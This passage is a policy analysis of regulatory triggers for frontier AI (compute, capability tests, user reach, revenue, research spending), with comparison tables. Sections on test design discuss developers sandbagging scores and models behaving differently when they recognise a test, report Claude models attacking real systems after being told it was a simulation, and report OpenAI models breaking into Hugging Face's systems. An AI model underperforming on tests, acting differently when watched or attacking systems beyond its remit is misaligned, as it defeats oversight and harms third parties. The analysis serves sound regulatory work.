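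| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for broad release |
| 31 July | Date on the finished framework |

The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the June controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the controls forced both models out of public access. These descriptions could both be accurate, because the Commerce Department treats access to a model as an export, and a company that cannot tell which users are foreign may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

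The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these events made the voluntary framework a licensing system in practice, because other developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. The White House denied that it was overseeing all new models, according to PBS. The critics have the better argument about the leading companies, since OpenAI held back a finished product until officials approved its wider release.

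These events provide little evidence about how well a capability trigger works. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark, so Commerce was almost certainly not responding to a model reaching a set score on it. Officials judged the models dangerous and used a power they already had. A published test might have constrained that judgement, or at least given Anthropic a result to dispute.

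### What is known about the framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios also reported that only participating companies could see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk. If so, a developer that publishes its model's weights is outside the framework, even if the model is just as good at hacking. Later in August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

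The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records. One is the seven-page framework, and 28 others are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

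Those messages are the best public evidence that the system is operating. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for at least one "covered" model five weeks before the framework was finished. The first is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which may be the model concerned. The index does not give the threshold, the number of covered models or whether any model has failed to qualify, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the trigger is wrong.

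### Late results

A capability trigger cannot require a company to protect a model's weights from the first day of training, because there is no model to test yet. Testing unfinished versions helps, but late stages such as reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability afterward.

Tying the test to a model's release lengthens the delay, because companies use their best models internally first. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. Some may never go on sale. IAPS recommends that the NSA explicitly consider internal models, and a law could go further by requiring tests before a company's own staff start using a model widely.

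### Scores that depend on the tester

The EU proposal's own trial shows that a test can give badly wrong results. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model designed to reason at length, came 31st out of 33 because it kept reaching its token limit before answering. DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, came fifth. Under the staged approach, R1 would have been excused from further tests after the first benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this failure and call the trial a proof of concept. Their table almost certainly contains another error, since it gives Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, 73 percent on the hardest mathematics problems and GPT-4o only 48 percent.

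A regulator can prevent many such mistakes by specifying the software, the instructions and the number of runs. Standard conditions are enough for ranking models, but a test for dangerous abilities has to measure the most a model can do, because an attacker will keep trying different methods and tools. Two competent teams may therefore get different results, and the law has to establish whose result counts. Under the EU proposal, the regulator's score would replace the developer's if the regulator got a substantially better result with the same methods.

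Developers might also deliberately lower their models' scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would damage a company's reputation, since customers use the same benchmarks to compare products. This is convincing for mathematics and programming, but not for tests of help with biological weapons, where a low score is good publicity. For such tests, regulators need access to the model, and employees who report cheating need protection.

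### Models that recognise a test

Test questions often look different from ordinary requests, and a model that recognises them may behave more cautiously than it would in normal use. A model can also be less cautious when it believes it is in a test. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, the Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

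When a model can recognise that it is being tested, a high score on a capability evaluation is more reliable than a low one. A model that breaks into a well-defended system must be able to do so, whether or not it recognises the test. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. Testers can reduce this doubt by fine-tuning a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks. Safety benchmarks are more vulnerable to recognition because they measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. If the model can tell a test from ordinary use, a safe answer in the test is weak evidence of safe behaviour elsewhere.

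A law could let a high score on a capability evaluation trigger duties on its own, but require more than a single low score to release a model from them.

### Using compute to choose which models to test

Someone must also decide which models to test. The June 2026 order works only if developers come forward voluntarily. Training compute can instead determine which models are tested, because a developer knows it early and a regulator can check it against other records. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the security tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, updated over time, so that developers know whether they face a review.

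In one possible combined system, a developer planning a training run above 10^25 operations would notify the regulator and protect the model's weights from the start. It would run inexpensive general benchmarks during training and again before using the model internally. If the model scored close to the leading models, it would then be tested for specific dangers, and the results would determine the developer's remaining duties.

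Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 32 models will cross 10^25 operations in 2026. Fully evaluating all of them would cost about €20 million at The Future Society's estimate of €620,000 each. Running the general benchmarks first would reduce that cost, because models like Llama 3.1 405B could be excused from the remaining evaluations.

They would not help with Qwen-2.5 72B, which never reaches the compute threshold. But general benchmarks are cheap enough to use well below it. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one specialist more than three days. At those limits, the six benchmarks they propose would take $6,000 and 18 days of work, or about $27,000 in total at the $148 an hour that Rinehart used for New York's bill. Testing a thousand models would cost $27 million. Fully evaluating them would cost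 roughly €460 million, even at The Future Society's lower estimate of about €460,000 each for models trained with 10^24 operations.

This weakens one of the main arguments for a high compute threshold, that testing smaller models would cost too much. A regulator could require the general benchmarks for every model above, say, 10^24 operations and reserve the expensive tests for those that score well. Specialised biology models would still need separate tests, since a protein model like ESM3 cannot answer general-knowledge questions.

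## User reach, revenue and spending as triggers

Lawmakers can base a trigger on how many people or businesses use a model, or on its developer's revenue and research spending, rather than on properties of the model such as training compute and evaluation scores. User counts suit rules about harms that grow with a model's audience, while revenue and spending suit rules about harms that come from how a developer works, including on models it never releases.

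### Risks that grow with use

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) designed a user-based trigger for the European Commission's research centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. They exclude people who only read AI-written articles, because counting them would include almost every internet user in the reach of every major model.

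The study's concern is small effects that add up across many users. A model that tends to argue against AI regulation may sway only a few of the people who ask about it. If it changes the mind of one user in a thousand, a model with 10,000 users changes ten minds and a model with 45 million changes 45,000. The study's other examples are gender stereotypes in stories, a bias towards American cultural norms and false information about climate change. A model doesn't need to be among the most capable to cause any of these.

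Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that these lesser harms are almost certainly happening already. They support this with examples rather than measurements of what users believe, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The EU's systemic-risk duties only partly address these harms. Protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce bias, although a developer could include tests for bias in its risk assessment. It is also unclear whether wide use alone brings a weak model under those duties. Recital 111 of the AI Act treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. The developer of a popular but weak model could use that definition to challenge a designation.

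### Counting a model's users

Röttger and colleagues propose requiring every large host of a model to report its EU users each month. Hosts would count registered users, the internet addresses of unregistered ones, and customers of the model's API (the interface through which other software uses it). A user would count only after making more than a set number of requests, which would exclude one-off visitors. The regulator would add up the figures for each model.

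The number of API customers can greatly understate how many people use a model. Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 2 million users and its API has 5,000 customers, one of which runs an app with 3 million users. The developer can see only about 2 million users, but if the app's operator also reports, the total is about 5 million. Adding reports together can count the same person more than once. For example, an office worker who uses the model in a chatbot, a word processor and a search engine could count as three people. Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to be negligible, but that is doubtful for a model built into many products.

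Counting business customers is easier because companies keep accounts for them. But under the AI Act's figure of 10,000 registered business users, a sole trader and a bank with millions of customers each count as one.

Users of open models are the hardest to count, because anyone can host the models and the developer may not know who does. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a million people or none. Surveys fail too, because few people know which version of a model they are using. Reports from hosts are better, but they would miss hosts too small to report and people who run the model on their own computers. The study does not settle whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand these reports.

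Nobody knows how many users most models have, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing a threshold, probably in the millions. If users are counted by model, a company could also avoid the threshold by dividing a chatbot's users among several similar models.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act counts a service's users, regardless of which model the service runs on. Its threshold of 45 million monthly users is a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5 percent, or about 22 million people, from its 2020 level. By October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The threshold therefore needs far less updating than one based on compute.

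Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers every six months, and designation can follow quickly. Shein, an online fashion retailer, opened its EU site to other sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million users the following February. The Commission designated it two months later.

Designating ChatGPT took longer. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had 120 million monthly users in the EU, and that the Commission hoped to decide on ChatGPT's status by the end of March. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine only on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The duties will therefore start about 15 months after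 OpenAI announced a figure far above the threshold.

ChatGPT was a difficult case because it is only partly a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million search users are only a fraction of its EU users, since ordinary chats do not always search the web. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system".

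A similar problem led to a court case over Zalando, an online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. Only the sales by other companies make it a platform under the Act. Zalando claimed about 30 million users for that part, based on its share of sales, while the Commission counted all 83 million people who used the site. The General Court accepted the higher figure because Zalando could not tell which users had seen other companies' products, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). An AI law could apply the same rule to a developer that cannot separate one model's users from another's.

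A week later, the Commission lost a different dispute over counting. It charges designated services an annual fee based on their user numbers, which it had calculated with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok but left them temporarily in effect. It held that the counting method was essential and belonged in a delegated act, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). An AI developer might try a similar argument against the Commission's non-binding rules for counting training compute.

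OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT now include assessing its effects on elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being. These effects overlap with the harms in the reach study, which weakens the case for a second user threshold in the AI Act. The case is stronger for chatbots that do not search the web, because the Digital Services Act may not cover them.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, combines company size with reach. The Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* and a European Commission guide set out the tests. The Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has:

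- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion over three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion
- a core service, such as a search engine, with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- user numbers above those levels in each of the last three financial years.

The three-year test makes sense for identifying entrenched market power but would be much too slow for AI safety, because a service launched in 2026 could not meet it before 2029.

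A company can rebut the presumption by showing exceptional circumstances, much as an AI developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China, but the General Court upheld its designation in 2024. The Commission can also, after an investigation, designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS (LexBlog, *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road*, 2025).

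### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, whichever models they build. Their first premise is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasons before answering, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models has since greatly strengthened this premise.

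They also reject dangerous capabilities as the trigger. Researchers disagree about what to measure, and one purpose of regulation is to find out. A developer that comes under the law only after discovering a danger has a reason not to look for one. Tests run by a regulator would weaken that incentive, but the regulator would need access to every model that might qualify.

Rules on how people use AI have a different weakness, which is that users can rarely detect or correct a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Such rules can also burden far more businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required a small firm to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

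Their next premise is that many risks arise from the company as a whole. A developer might let a rival steal a secret training method, overlook an employee's sabotage, or combine two models that are safe only separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that auditors should examine whole companies, because a model can cause harm without being released. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's many co-authors, so it is not independent support.

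This premise supports company-wide duties better than it supports a company-based trigger. A law could cover any developer with one model above a compute threshold and then regulate all of that developer's work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step.

The last premise is that the leading companies change more slowly than their models and that legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods, so a spending threshold should need fewer updates. That is plausible, though a fixed dollar amount also becomes outdated as research budgets grow.

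One sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At Clark's 2024 prices, $1 billion would buy about 14 training runs of 10^26 operations. A company could therefore train several models above the American compute threshold and stay below the spending threshold. The sample definition also covers only research aimed at abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition, which leaves much room for legal dispute.

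One objection is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent companies that share the work.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers with small budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. A spending threshold does not help with cheap, specialised biology tools.

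Revenue is easier to audit than research spending but is a weaker sign of frontier work. It mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply, and California's SB 53 uses it for that purpose. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, by contrast, add a spending test.

### Four difficult cases

The following table applies five triggers to four hypothetical developers. The thresholds are 10^26 operations, a test score close to those of the leading models, 45 million monthly EU users, $500 million in annual revenue and $1 billion in annual research spending.

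| Case | Compute | Capability | Users | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product; leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations; $2 billion spent last year | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small model trained with 10^24 operations; 60 million EU users; developer has $200 million in revenue and spends $100 million | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Near-leading open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations; 50 million EU users across hundreds of hosts; developer has $50 million in revenue and spends $400 million | No | Yes | Only if hosts report | No | No |
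| Leading model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and used only by its developer, which has $10 billion in revenue and spends $15 billion | No | Yes, if tested | No | Yes | Yes |

Revenue should not be the only company test, because it could miss a laboratory with no product. The Digital Markets Act's alternative test, market value, could also cover such a laboratory if investors valued it highly enough, although a private company's valuation may be months old.

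Whether a law should cover a small but popular model depends on the law's purpose. Covering it makes sense in a law about bias or elections, but the model would be a false positive in a law about biological weapons.

A capability evaluation works best for the open-weight model because anyone can test published weights, but the law should still require a test before release.

Andrš (2026) reports in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that the company later said an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. A user threshold would almost certainly have missed that model. A revenue or spending threshold would cover its developer, but this would help only if the resulting duties extended to internal models.

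Compute does badly in the table partly because of the threshold used. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover every case except the popular small model, although developers could still dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to models they have not released.

The final table compares the triggers more generally.

| Trigger | What it measures | When it is known | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
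| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Before training, as an estimate | Capable models trained efficiently; tools added later |
| General capability score | Performance on standard benchmarks | Once there is a version to test | Specialised models; models that underperform in tests |
| Dangerous-capability test | Ability to do a specific harmful task | Once there is a version to test | Dangers that nobody tested for |
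| Users | People who interact directly with a model or service | After release | Internal models; many users of open models |
| Business customers | Firms registered to use a model | After release | Internal models; the number of people each firm serves |
| Revenue | The developer's sales | At the end of each financial year | Laboratories that sell little or nothing |
| Research spending | The developer's investment in AI | Before training, from budgets and past accounts | Dangerous models from developers with small budgets |
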